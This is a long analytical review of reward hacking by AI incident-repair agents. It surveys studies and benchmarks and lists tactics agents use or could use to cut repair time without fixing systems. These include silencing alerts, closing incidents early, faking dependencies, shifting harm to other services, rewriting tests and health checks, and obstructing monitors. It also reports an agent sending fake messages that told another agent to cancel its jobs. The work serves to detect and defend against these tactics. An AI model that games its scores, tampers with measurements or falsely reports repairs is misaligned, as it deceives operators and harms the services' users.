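
Skalse and colleagues consider their definition arguably too strict because it doesn't account for how small a disagreement is or how unlikely training is to find it. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

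### Worse than a trusted policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, object that almost no realistic proxy could pass such a test. They start from how people choose proxies: designers picture ordinary behaviour and pick a number that goes with what they want. The definition therefore needs a base policy, such as the way engineers repair the system today. A reward $\tilde R$ counts as a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two are positively correlated over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

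$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0$$

In this formula $J$ is scaled so that it equals the average reward per step, and each $\sigma$ is a standard deviation under the base policy. The proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy:

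$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)$$

The correlation requirement excludes absurd proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Laidlaw and colleagues also use the base policy in their remedy, which keeps the trained agent close to that policy.

In one of their simulations, a program controls a few self-driving cars among human drivers. Higher average speed normally goes with shorter commutes, so speed is a reasonable proxy. The program trained on speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. The true reward, based on total commute time, fell from −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. In all five environments they tested, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestricted training on the proxy led to a lower true reward than the base policy's. Three of the five environments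 came from earlier research on reward hacking, so the experiments show that the definition fits known cases but don't show how common such cases are.

Suppose the engineers always make the lasting fix for the memory leak. Their repairs vary in length, and longer repairs mean longer outages, so repair time and downtime correlate strongly. An agent that minimises repair time would switch to restarts, which the engineers never used, and raise downtime from 1.33 to 8 minutes a day. Repair time is therefore hackable in this sense too. But if the engineers already restart the service every time, their current policy already minimises repair time. Under this definition there is no hacking, although downtime is still 8 minutes a day.

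Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, criticise both definitions. The fact that two rewards are hackable doesn't tell an operator whether the resulting agent helps or harms. The base policy is a free choice, so an agent that falls short of an excellent one may still be useful. A single threshold also can't separate slightly worse from disastrous. They propose to measure harm from $V^{\emptyset}$, the value if nobody deploys the agent and people carry on as before. A second reference point, $V^{\perp}$, is the value of a world whose state has nothing to do with what people want. Performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

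$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}$$

For a recovery agent, $V^{\emptyset}$ represents the service as the engineers alone would maintain it. If the agent replaces their lasting fix with restarts, users lose less than seven minutes a day, which is harmful but would probably put $\eta$ near zero. An agent that erased the customer database and its backups would have a much higher $\eta$. It would be hard to quantify $V^{\perp}$ for a real service, but comparing the service with and without the agent is practical. Tian and colleagues' benchmark makes a similar comparison, except that no human steps in during its no-action runs.

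### Charging for downtime over a longer period

The network-repair model of Littman and colleagues counts no downtime after a repair succeeds, so the restart counts as 2 minutes and the fix as 40. If the episode instead lasts a month and every minute of downtime counts, the restarts add up to 240 minutes and the fix still takes 40. An agent trained the same way then picks the fix, but would switch to restarts if the fault returned less often than once every 36 hours.

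The period has to be longer than five days, because restarts take 20 incidents to add up to the fix's 40 minutes. An agent with a three-day horizon would still restart. Many training methods have no fixed end and instead give later minutes less weight through a discount factor $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ applies once every six hours, endless restarts total $2/(1-\gamma)$ minutes and the monthly fix totals $40/(1-\gamma^{120})$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the totals are 20 and 40, so the agent restarts. At $\gamma=0.99$ they are 200 and about 57, so it chooses the fix. The agent switches to the fix when $\gamma$ is just above 0.95.

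Downtime still leaves out many kinds of harm. With the slower leak that returns every two days, restarts cause 30 minutes of downtime a month and the fix causes 40, so the agent restarts the service 15 times. If each restart discards the orders customers are placing, the shop loses orders 15 times a month to avoid ten minutes of downtime. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots that pool what they learn, acknowledges that its model of recovery time similarly ignores the work in progress lost in a fleet-wide restart. Downtime also doesn't count corrupted records or weakened security settings and, like MTTR, it ignores severity.

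A longer horizon also gives the agent more to gain from interfering with the measurement. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proves that ordinary reinforcement learning gives an agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards in an episode. An agent trained only on its immediate reward lacks that incentive. In one of the paper's simulations, an agent that moved blocks was meant to score once, but it learned to obstruct the camera monitoring it and score twice. A repair agent penalised for downtime over a month could similarly gain reward for the whole month by disabling a monitor. Karwowski and colleagues also found that imperfect proxies did less damage when agents were short-sighted. Both results come from small artificial settings, so they show the direction of the effect but not its size in a data centre.

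### Five explanations for a misleading score

When an agent's score and the state of the system disagree, the operator needs to know why, because the remedies differ.

| Explanation | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misspecification | The score omits or misjudges something the operator wants | MTTR ignores how soon the fault returns |
| Specification gaming | The agent earns a high score in a way nobody intended | The agent learns to restart and never fix |
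| Reward tampering | The agent interferes with the measurement | The agent edits the health check so that it always passes |
| Noisy measurement | Chance moves the score | One of two equal agents happens to meet a ten-hour outage |
| Incompetence | The agent tries to repair the system and fails | The agent misreads a log and restarts the wrong service |

Misspecification is a fault in the score that exists before anyone trains an agent. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites an earlier division of these faults into misweighting, ontological and scope errors. In repair, a misweighting error could be giving data loss too little weight, and an ontological error could be treating a closed ticket as a working service. A scope error could be counting only the time until the incident closes, as happens when MTTR leaves out recurrence.

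Specification gaming also requires an agent that exploits the fault. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly on the evaluation but the developers or users didn't intend it. By that test, the same restart isn't gaming if the operator's instructions call for it, because the agent is doing as intended and only the metric misleads. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards from loopholes in the environment, because designers correct a flawed reward by changing it and a loophole by fixing bugs or adding constraints, though it describes the boundary as fuzzy.

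Skalse and colleagues treat reward tampering as a special case of reward hacking. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment in which language models were trained on tasks that were increasingly easy to game, and then rewrote their own reward functions without having been trained to. This happened in less than 1 per cent of cases and the training was artificial, but retraining didn't eliminate the behaviour. The experiment is evidence that tampering can emerge, but only weak evidence that an ordinary repair agent would tamper with its reward.

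Measurement errors aren't always harmful. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a proxy that is wrong by a constant still ranks everything correctly. If every repair clock starts two minutes late, MTTR records 0 minutes for the restart and 38 for the fix, which keeps their order. The same delay would ruin the month-long downtime score, because the error recurs with each incident and the number of incidents depends on the agent. The score would record no downtime for 120 restarts and 38 minutes for the one fix, so the agent would go back to restarting.

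When a proxy's errors are random, the effect of optimising it depends most on how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that heavily optimising a proxy can become useless or even harmful, depending on how long the tail of its errors is.

More training usually helps an incompetent agent, but it can strengthen gaming if the score is misspecified. It can be hard to tell from a single incident whether an agent is incompetent or gaming its score. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) made this easier by planting exploits in text games and automatically recording every use. In one test, three models played series of ten word-guessing games with the answer hidden in a file. They often needed several games to find the file, but a model that had used it once almost always did so again,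 which makes confusion an unlikely explanation.

### Does optimising repair time harm systems?

The argument that it does has five premises:

1. Repair time leaves out things that the operator cares about.
2. The agent can take some action that shortens repairs and damages those things.
3. Optimisation finds this action and makes the agent prefer it.
4. The service as a whole then does worse than it would have without the agent.
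5. The operator doesn't notice in time to correct it.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) counts an operational repair as successful only if it restores service, preserves unrelated behaviour and data, and survives a restart. Repair time covers only the first of these. But every practical score omits something, and Wahi notes that even a single number can rank outcomes perfectly for a particular task. If all repairs last and none does damage, a faster repair is better. The omissions matter only when the agent's choices affect what the score leaves out, as they do when a fault can recur.

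Skalse and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the proxy and the true objective disagree somewhere among all stochastic policies, but not that the disagreement is large. Whether a harmful shortcut exists depends on what the agent is allowed to do. An agent limited to restarts as safe as Candea's microreboots has few ways to cause damage. An agent with ordinary permissions can use a standard restart as the shortcut when a service is leaking, and one with full command-line access has many more options.

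Optimising a proxy doesn't always harm the true objective. Karwowski and colleagues trained agents on randomly generated proxies in small simulated problems, and true reward fell from its peak as optimisation increased in 19.3 per cent of the experiments. That share depends on how they generated the rewards, so it can't be used to estimate how likely optimising repair time is to cause harm.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of language models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rose by 32 to 170 per cent, most sharply in coding tasks, though none of their eight settings involved repairing a live system. Selecting outputs by score, without further training, can have a similar effect. In Wahi's worked example with five possible outputs, a program draws several samples and keeps the one with the highest score. As the number of samples grows, true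 quality rises from 0.31 to 0.68, then falls towards 0.10.

Optimisation is very likely to find the restart, which takes much less searching than most exploits. It is among the first actions an agent would try, and the agent is rewarded within two minutes, while under a per-incident score the fix earns nothing for the outages it prevents. Optimisation is less certain to find exploits that take several coordinated steps.

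Even then, the service as a whole may improve. Suppose it also has ten unrelated faults a month, which engineers fix in 40 minutes each and the agent fixes properly in 5. The agent saves 350 minutes on those and loses 200 by restarting the service instead of fixing the leak, so users gain 150 minutes. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with the engineers as the base policy, this isn't hacking, although an agent that also fixed the leak would have saved the full 350. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a more favourable case, in which the proxy stops being informative under heavy optimisation but the goal still reaches its maximum. This could happen if all the leading agents repaired everything properly and differed only by seconds. Establishing overall harm therefore requires comparing what users experience with and without the agent, because a flaw in the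 score isn't enough to show it.

An engineer reading the incident list would quickly notice 120 failures a month from the same service. But operators use recovery agents partly so that nobody has to read every incident, and a dashboard with only MTTR would show an excellent two minutes. Neither the list nor the dashboard would show the lost orders, so the operator might learn of them only when customers complained.

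## Ways to shorten repair time without repairing the system

There are at least seven ways to shorten repair time without repairing the system, such as repeatedly restarting a leaking service. Researchers have seen trained agents use some of these, mostly in games, simulations and coding tasks. The only support for the others is the argument that a repair-time score would reward them.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) describes automatic detectors for reward hacking that work partly by comparing an agent's proxy reward with its true reward. On 2,156 training episodes labelled by experts, the detectors found 82 per cent of the cases, and about one alarm in five was false. Operators can rarely compare the two rewards, so they have to look for more specific signs, which differ for each way of shortening repair time without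 repairing the system.

### Silencing the alert or closing the incident early

A repair clock usually stops when the monitoring or ticketing system records an event, such as an alert clearing. An agent that can trigger that event directly can stop the clock without repairing anything. Suppose an alert fires when more than 5 per cent of payments fail, and 8 per cent are failing. The agent could raise the threshold to 10 per cent, and the alert would clear within seconds. It could also wait until the failure rate dips below 5 per cent for a minute, then close the ticket.

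To notice the raised threshold, the operator needs a measure of the payment failure rate that doesn't depend on the alert rule. After a real repair, that rate falls when the alert clears, but here it stays at 8 per cent. Closing an incident early tends to lead to a second one with the same cause soon after.

Many alerts are noise, so changing an alert rule isn't suspicious in itself. *AlertGuardian* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents rewrite noisy rules, by default every 30 minutes. A reviewing agent sends a new rule back if it has syntax errors, loses critical alerts or still produces too much noise. The check for lost alerts distinguishes maintenance from silencing. An operator could make a similar check by running the new rule on past incidents to see whether it would have fired. A rule change deserves closer review if it happens during the incident it silences.

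The claim that training would teach agents to silence alerts is so far supported only by argument, but some scores would clearly reward doing so. According to Fu and colleagues, the benchmark ITBench counts a fault as mitigated once its alert clears. In their own tests, agents often declared an incident over too early, but Fu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the agents not knowing when they were done.

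### Relieving the symptom

An agent can also make the failing check pass without fixing the defect. In *SREGym*, a benchmark for agents that repair live systems, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) report that a generic loop that keeps restarting pods (the units in which the Kubernetes platform runs software) clears the alert in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems while leaving the defect in place. The loop doesn't diagnose or learn, so this is evidence about the test, not about agents. But an agent trained on such a test would need very little exploration to find the same solution.

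If a service won't start because a library is missing, a language-model agent can get it to start by writing a stand-in with the same name. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) reports this behaviour in agents that were supposed to get software running, where tests passed only because an agent had faked the missing component. Telling agents not to do this made it less common but didn't stop it, and some agents broke a rule they had just quoted. The samples were small, and repair time wasn't the goal, so the result shows only that such agents will sometimes satisfy a check in this way.

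A quick restart can still be good practice if a lasting fix follows. Operators can distinguish a legitimate temporary fix from the shortcut by checking whether a task remains open for the underlying defect or the incident was simply closed. They can also detect the shortcut by repeating whatever triggered the fault. In the case of the missing library, the operator can call a function that the real library provides and check whether it works.

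### Moving the harm elsewhere

The clock for an incident usually covers one service, and an agent can make that service healthy at the expense of something else. It might do so in several ways:

- An overloaded checkout service responds quickly again because the agent turns away half the customers before their requests reach it.
- A queue of 40,000 unsent order confirmations drops to zero because the agent deletes them.
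- A struggling database recovers because the agent moves its traffic to a neighbouring one, which fails 20 minutes later as a separate incident.

Each of these can also be the right decision. Turning away some requests may save the rest, and a neighbouring database may have ample capacity for the extra load. To tell the difference, the operator has to measure what happens outside the repaired service. Every customer request should have received a proper answer, and every message that left the queue should have been delivered. Comparing neighbouring services' error rates before and after the repair would reveal the overloaded database.

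The best early evidence that training produces such behaviour comes from Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt's *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They trained agents on nine flawed proxies in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game. They varied the agents' capability mainly by changing the size of the neural network, but also through longer training, finer control and better observations.

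In one traffic task, an agent controls a car that has to merge onto a highway. The proxy is average speed and the true objective includes short commutes, as in the later traffic experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks left the car stopped on the ramp, which raised the average speed but made the average commute much longer.

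With five of the nine proxies, larger networks earned less true reward. In four of those five, the drop was sudden, and the agent's behaviour changed in kind above a certain network size. A recovery agent could similarly behave well until its operator replaces the underlying model with a stronger one, even if the way it is scored stays the same. Tests of the weaker model would then give little warning of the change.

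The other four proxies did no harm as the networks grew. In the Atari game, for example, larger networks given a reward for surviving without shooting also scored more points. One of the five harmful cases is open to dispute. In the blood-sugar task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a loss because they chose the patient's expected costs as the true reward, but another patient might prefer the safer treatment.

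They also tried to detect the bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one; guessing would score 50 per cent. Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. An operator who compares a new recovery agent's actions with the engineers' usual ones might therefore miss the problem.

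More recent evidence concerns harm to another agent. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) placed two language-model agents on a shared computing cluster. The scheduler stopped each agent from interfering directly with the other's jobs, but the agents could message each other. Ten fake system messages told the recipient to cancel its own jobs, in one case "to avoid account suspension". All ten came from one model, Gemini, which had 100 runs as the sender. Neither agent was repairing anything, but the scheduler's restrictions still weren't enough to protect the other agent's jobs.

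### Generating easy incidents

An agent can lower its mean time to repair (MTTR) by causing or recording extra short incidents, which bring down the average. It might restart a healthy cache at night, wait for the alert and bring the cache back in 20 seconds. It might also open a ticket for every brief error, or record one long outage as several short ones.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar loop in the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Human players see the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. Although it kept catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

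A recurring fault is like a reappearing target in the boat-racing game, and a stable service is like the finish line. The boat's targets came back by themselves, as faults do when an agent restarts a leaking service without fixing the leak. The comparison doesn't extend to an agent that deliberately causes faults, and there is no experimental evidence for the argument that recovery agents would do this.

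Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for progress on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\Phi$ gives each state a fixed value and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Suppose an agent earns 10 points for each incident it repairs. Breaking a service and repairing it then earns 10 points every time. If $\Phi$ is instead 10 for a healthy service and 0 for a broken one, and there is no discounting, the agent loses 10 points when the service breaks and gets them back when it recovers. The loop earns nothing.

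MTTR can't be corrected by adding such a term, because it is a ratio and not a sum of rewards. Total downtime avoids the problem more simply, since every outage the agent causes adds to it. An operator who has only MTTR can check whether many short incidents begin within minutes of the agent's own actions. If they do, the agent is causing some of the incidents it repairs. A more sensitive alarm would also add short incidents, but they wouldn't follow the agent's actions.

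### Avoiding hard incidents

The opposite trick is to remove long incidents from the average. Suppose eight of an agent's ten incidents take 5 minutes to repair and two take 3 hours. If the agent repairs all ten, its MTTR is 40 minutes. If it hands the two hard ones to engineers, and the engineers' time is recorded separately, its MTTR is 5 minutes. Leaving the hard incidents open could have the same effect.

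Operators often want an agent to hand over hard incidents, so a high escalation rate is weak evidence of gaming. An agent can't lower its measured repair time just by escalating hard incidents if every incident is timed from onset to restoration, whoever finishes the repair. The operator can then compare total repair time with the total before the agent was introduced. An agent that spends an hour on a hard incident before escalating it, or escalates it with no useful findings, will increase that total.

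Some benchmarks already guard against this. Tian and colleagues calculate their overall score by dividing by the number of all injected faults, including those whose symptoms disappear before the next measurement. Clark and colleagues count a run that times out as taking the full 30 minutes. Even so, the fastest agent in their tests wasn't the most successful. Without background disturbances, OpenAI's Codex averaged 376 seconds and repaired the system in 63.7 per cent of runs, while Stratus, a specialised repair agent using Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, averaged 771 seconds and succeeded in 78.5 per cent. The timeout rule penalises only runs that time out, so an agent that quickly submits a failed repair can still have a short average time.

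A reward can also make inaction attractive. *OpenSec* (2026) tests agents that respond to cyberattacks. Its reward penalises isolating the wrong machine more than doing nothing, and has no penalty for failing to contain the attacker. An unsure agent can therefore avoid the larger penalty by leaving a compromised machine alone. The larger penalty is reasonable because isolating a healthy machine causes an outage, and the paper warns that the total reward alone is "not a sufficient deployment metric". The design shows how an incentive to avoid hard cases can arise, but the paper reports no experiment in which an agent learned to avoid them.

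### Guessing before gathering evidence

Diagnosis takes time, so a score that penalises time also penalises diagnosis. In Littman and colleagues' network-repair example, a 50-millisecond test was worth running because it avoided a useless repair in the same incident. Skipping the test can score better when tests are slow and the score leaves out the damage from a wrong repair. When a website slows down, for example, an agent may roll back the latest release without reading a log. If this works in six incidents out of ten, the agent's repair times will look good, but in the other four, customers lose a working feature and the website stays slow.

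Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, ran a reward experiment that bears on this. They trained a small language model on a security task in which a program checks whether the agent has succeeded. A round is one call to the model together with the tools it uses, and each training run allowed 20 rounds. The basic reward was 1 for success and −1 for failure. A successful run could also earn a round bonus of

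$$1-\frac{H}{20}$$

where $H$ is the round in which it succeeded. A second optional term, worth at most 0.1, rewarded successful runs for using less computing and tool time. All four combinations started from the same model and trained for 1,000 steps. Every 100 steps, the researchers tested each agent in 100 runs on cases it hadn't trained on.

| Reward | Best checkpoint: success within 5 rounds | Best checkpoint: success within 20 rounds | Step 1,000: success within 20 rounds |
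|---|---|---|---|
| Success only | 50% | 88% | 83% |
| With round bonus | 80% | 90% | 75% |
| With time cost | 67% | 90% | 87% |
| With both | 63% | 87% | 79% |

The round bonus made the agent much faster at its best checkpoint, and peak success was similar across the four reward settings. By step 1,000, however, success was 8 points lower with the bonus than without it, whether or not the reward included a time penalty. Normann and colleagues call optimisation of the round count "a plausible reason" for the lower success. Agents trained with the bonus often tried familiar moves in the first round, before they had seen any evidence that these would work, which suits familiar cases better than new ones.

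The size of the bonus makes this explanation believable. A success in the first round earns 1.95 and a success in the twentieth earns 1. An agent that succeeds in the first round in 68 per cent of runs and fails in the rest earns as much on average as one that always succeeds in the last round. The time cost is too small to ever justify giving up more than about 5 per cent of successes. An agent can usually try again after a wrong guess, so the pressure to guess is weaker than this extreme case suggests.

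Overfitting and chance are other possible explanations. Success on new cases fell after its peak under all four rewards while success in training stayed high, which suggests ordinary overfitting. Each success rate comes from 100 runs, so each 8-point difference has a standard error of 5 to 6 points, though chance is less likely because the difference appears in both comparisons. The experiment also doesn't show that counting rounds is worse than measuring time, because the round bonus could be ten times as large as the time penalty.

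In a study of agents that repair live systems, Clark and colleagues found that every agent they inspected pursued the first plausible anomaly, even when it was a harmless disturbance. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the true cause but ignored it because it didn't fit that anomaly. The agents did investigate before acting, running on average about 19 to 28 read-only commands before their first change. Depending on the agent and the conditions, 22 to 62 per cent of runs with a wrong diagnosis still ended in a successful repair. Some agents recognised a symptom and applied a fix that happened to work, and others corrected themselves when the failure persisted.

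A successful repair is therefore weak evidence of a correct diagnosis. The order of events in the agent's log is better evidence, because an agent with good reason to roll back a release will first have looked at something that links the fault to it. Testing the agent on unfamiliar faults is also useful, because guessing does the most harm there.

### Tampering with the measurement

The last route is reward tampering, such as editing a health check or moving the recorded start of an incident from 10:00 to 10:40. This route has the most evidence from trained agents, although that evidence comes from coding and office tasks.

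*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a small test bed for measuring such tampering exactly. The model has to combine a set of numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. It receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and it can rewrite both. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward, which the model never sees, is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. A run counts as reward hacking if it earns the proxy reward but not the true reward.

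When the researchers trained eight small models directly with reinforcement learning, two learned to cheat. They then tried training models on worked examples before reinforcement learning, using 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini that had passed the test. In about 1.2 per cent of those solutions, o4-mini had cheated without being asked to. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which hadn't cheated under reinforcement learning alone, cheated in more than 96 per cent of its final tests under the new procedure. Llama-3.1-8B almost never cheated under either procedure.

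The two models that the researchers examined closely cheated in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrote the test so that it always passed. A smaller model, which had learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach. In operations, rewriting the test is like disabling a health check, and changing the target is like relaxing the service level objective until the broken service meets it.

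The result matters for recovery agents that learn from past repairs, because a company that trains one on every incident with a closed ticket will include tickets that somebody closed without a repair. Later training on repair time could then amplify that habit. Khalifa and colleagues found that removing the cheating examples beforehand kept cheating near zero throughout reinforcement learning. Penalising cheating during training also worked, and required only an automatic comparison of the files before and after each run. Strict instructions not to modify the test suppressed cheating too, but the model then stopped solving puzzles altogether.

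Larger agents tamper as well. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 456 agent runs and found reward hacking in 314 of them, or 69 per cent. These figures are better evidence of how agents cheat than of how often they do, because of how the runs were chosen. The researchers selected them from more than 31,000 public runs on three benchmarks, keeping only those with complete records. The sample includes runs in which somebody had deliberately elicited the cheating, as well as attempts that failed, and 383 of the 456 runs came from one benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3.

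In one of these runs, an agent asked to prove a theorem switched off the proof checker's final check and submitted an invalid proof, which received full marks. In another task, one agent worked out the answer from the data while another downloaded it from the internet, and both received the same score. The first attempt to cheat typically came 60 per cent of the way through a run, after legitimate work, so a reviewer who reads only the beginning would usually miss it.

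Zheng and colleagues found that records kept by the surrounding infrastructure were much more reliable than the agent's own transcript. When their system reached a verdict on whether a run was honest or cheating, it was right 96 per cent of the time. A language model given only the transcript, the task and the result was right 36 per cent of the time. For a recovery agent, the corresponding evidence would be a log that the agent can't edit, recording changes to health checks and incident times.

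They also found that running the test in a separate environment would have protected 82 to 95 per cent of the tasks exposed to four kinds of interference, such as reading hidden answers or altering the test. It made no difference where a crashed test counted as a pass or where the test measured the wrong thing. A health check on a separate machine would likewise be safe from the agent's edits, but it would still pass after a restart that leaves the leak in place.

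## What tests of incident-response agents found

In 2026 several research groups let language-model agents repair broken systems, then checked the repairs more strictly than an ordinary health check would. The results show how often a service that is running again hasn't been properly repaired. They are weaker evidence about reward hacking, because none of the groups used the scores to train an agent.

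### Two gates on live systems

Fu and colleagues built Incident-Arena from 20 repair tasks on three running applications: a workplace chat service modelled on Slack (13 tasks), the business software ERPNext (six) and the online shop Saleor (one). Each task contains one to three planted faults, such as too few database connections or a wrong permission. Simulated users send requests throughout. The agent gets a brief description of the problem, read-only access to metrics and logs, and a limited set of commands. It has an hour to repair the system and declare the incident over.

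The benchmark then stops the agent's program and applies two sets of checks, which Fu and colleagues call gates:

- **Outcome gate.** For three minutes of fresh traffic, the share of successful requests, the response times and the error rate must stay within limits measured earlier on the healthy system.
- **Safety gate.** The benchmark restarts the affected service or sets off the fault's trigger again, and the repair must still be in place. The agent must also have changed only what the task allows and left protected data intact.

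A trial succeeds only if it passes both gates. The grading uses no language model and counts missing evidence as a failure. Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu, with three trials of each task at every available level of reasoning effort.

| | Passed safety gate | Failed safety gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed outcome gate | 1,139 | 990 | 2,129 |
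| Failed outcome gate | 246 | 625 | 871 |
| Total | 1,385 | 1,615 | 3,000 |

Agents restored service in 71 per cent of trials but passed both the outcome gate and the safety gate in only 38 per cent. Of the 2,129 trials that passed the outcome gate, 990 (46.5 per cent) failed the safety gate. A reward based on recovery alone would have given those 990 trials the same credit as sound repairs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest full success rate, at 59 per cent, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 had the lowest, at 26 per cent.

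The 46.5 per cent figure depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The rate was 54 per cent for the chat service, 24 per cent for the other two applications together, and between 4 and 92 per cent for single tasks. Some agents may also have broken limits they didn't know about, since their instructions contained only the minimum needed for the task. The paper's figures also don't fully agree. Its classification of failures covers 1,948 trials, while the table above covers 1,861, and it reports 340 trials that applied the full repair and failed only the outcome gate, compared with 246 in the table. The table is therefore a rough guide to the size of the problem.

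### Lost repairs and early declarations

The classification of failures gives more detail about what went wrong. One trial can have several of these problems.

| Problem | Failed trials |
|---|---|
| A planted fault or the damage it had done remained | 809 |
| The repair didn't survive a restart or the next trigger | 782 |
| The agent declared the incident over while the service was still outside its limits | 756 |
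| The agent changed something the task didn't allow | 448 |
| The agent ran out of time or steps | 317 |

Agents often stopped after fixing part of the problem. In the tasks with more than one fault, they applied only part of the reference repair in 595 trials. They declared 549 of these complete, but only 15 of the 595 passed.

Of the 1,638 trials in which agents carried out every action in the reference repair, 672 still failed. About half of these failed only because the service hadn't recovered. In some, a queue was still draining or a restart was still in progress, but more often the fault had left damage, such as duplicated records, that still needed cleaning up. Most of the others failed a safety check, for example because the agent set the number of database connections correctly and later raised it above the permitted maximum.

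The data don't support a simple rule that agents should wait longer before declaring an incident over. Agents that declared within two minutes of their last correct action passed 72 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for those that took ten minutes or more. Differences in task difficulty don't fully explain the gap, because quicker declarations also did better within 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data to compare. One likely reason is that agents used the extra time to change other things. Agents that made further changes after a full repair passed 53 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for those that left the system alone. This doesn't prove that the extra changes caused the failures, because an agent may also have kept working after noticing a real problem.

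More reasoning made little difference to the success rate. Among the eight models with five effort settings, it rose from 39.2 per cent at the lowest setting to 43.8 per cent at the highest. That gain was within the margin of error, and the cost per trial more than doubled.

Fu and colleagues also ran a stress test in which no repair could last. A process outside the agent's reach restored a database fault about once a second, and the agent had to report whether it had resolved the fault. It reported failure in six of 17 runs and success in the other 11, each time after a test write that happened to succeed before the fault returned. The outcome gate rejected all 11 false reports, but a score based on the agent's report or on a single check made before the fault returned would have counted them as repairs. When nothing restored the fault, the same agent repaired it and reported correctly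 in all 17 runs. Based on the logs, the agent therefore appears to have been overconfident after one good result rather than trying to deceive.

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, describe a similar tendency to stop at the first visible sign of success. They tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks. The agents passed 91.5 per cent of checks on whether the system worked, 80.9 per cent on whether the repair lasted, and 38.9 per cent on whether they had cleaned up afterwards. These checks cover different mixes of tasks, so the figures don't follow the same repairs over time, and the cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. In one of those two, the agents often got the service working but almost always left the incident marked as open, which is the opposite of closing it too early.

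### Why most of this isn't proven gaming

A repair that fails the safety gate isn't by itself evidence of gaming. Fu and colleagues neither trained the agents on the benchmark's scores nor showed them the checks, so the agents had no chance to learn which shortcuts would pass. Earlier training on other tasks may have taught the models to stop as soon as a test succeeds, but this experiment can't show whether it did.

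In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 successful runs on five benchmarks of coding and other computer work, looking for successes that the agent hadn't earned. They classified an unearned success as reward hacking only if there was evidence of three things: a concrete way around the evaluation, a knowing decision to use it, and an actual or intended effect on the grade. In one case, an agent wrote the seven requested tests but put them in a new file, although the grading rules required an existing one. This showed that the check was weak, but not that the agent had cheated. By this standard, a temporary repair counts as reward hacking only if there is evidence that the agent knew it was temporary and used it to pass.

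Fu and colleagues looked for such intent by having four language models read each trial and give it a suspicion score from 0 to 1. Trials that scored at least 0.3 counted as suspicious, a group that includes searches for solution files and other dubious actions, most of which didn't affect the result. Trials that scored at least 0.85 went in the exploit tier, for strategies meant to pass the checks without the intended repair. The table covers the 2,272 trials that all four models scored.

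| Judge | Flagged | In the exploit tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.4% | 1.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68.3% | 3.2% |

The judges differed mainly in their threshold for flagging a trial. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, for example, ranked the trials in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.85), but one flagged more than three times as many as the other. Even the strictest judge put only 3.2 per cent of trials in the exploit tier, while a third of all trials in the benchmark restored service and then failed the safety gate.

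These low figures don't rule out gaming. Fu and colleagues don't establish which judge is most accurate, and nearly all the missing trials are ones that at least one judge refused to score. Another reason for caution is that Zheng and colleagues found that a model reading only transcripts was usually wrong about cheating.

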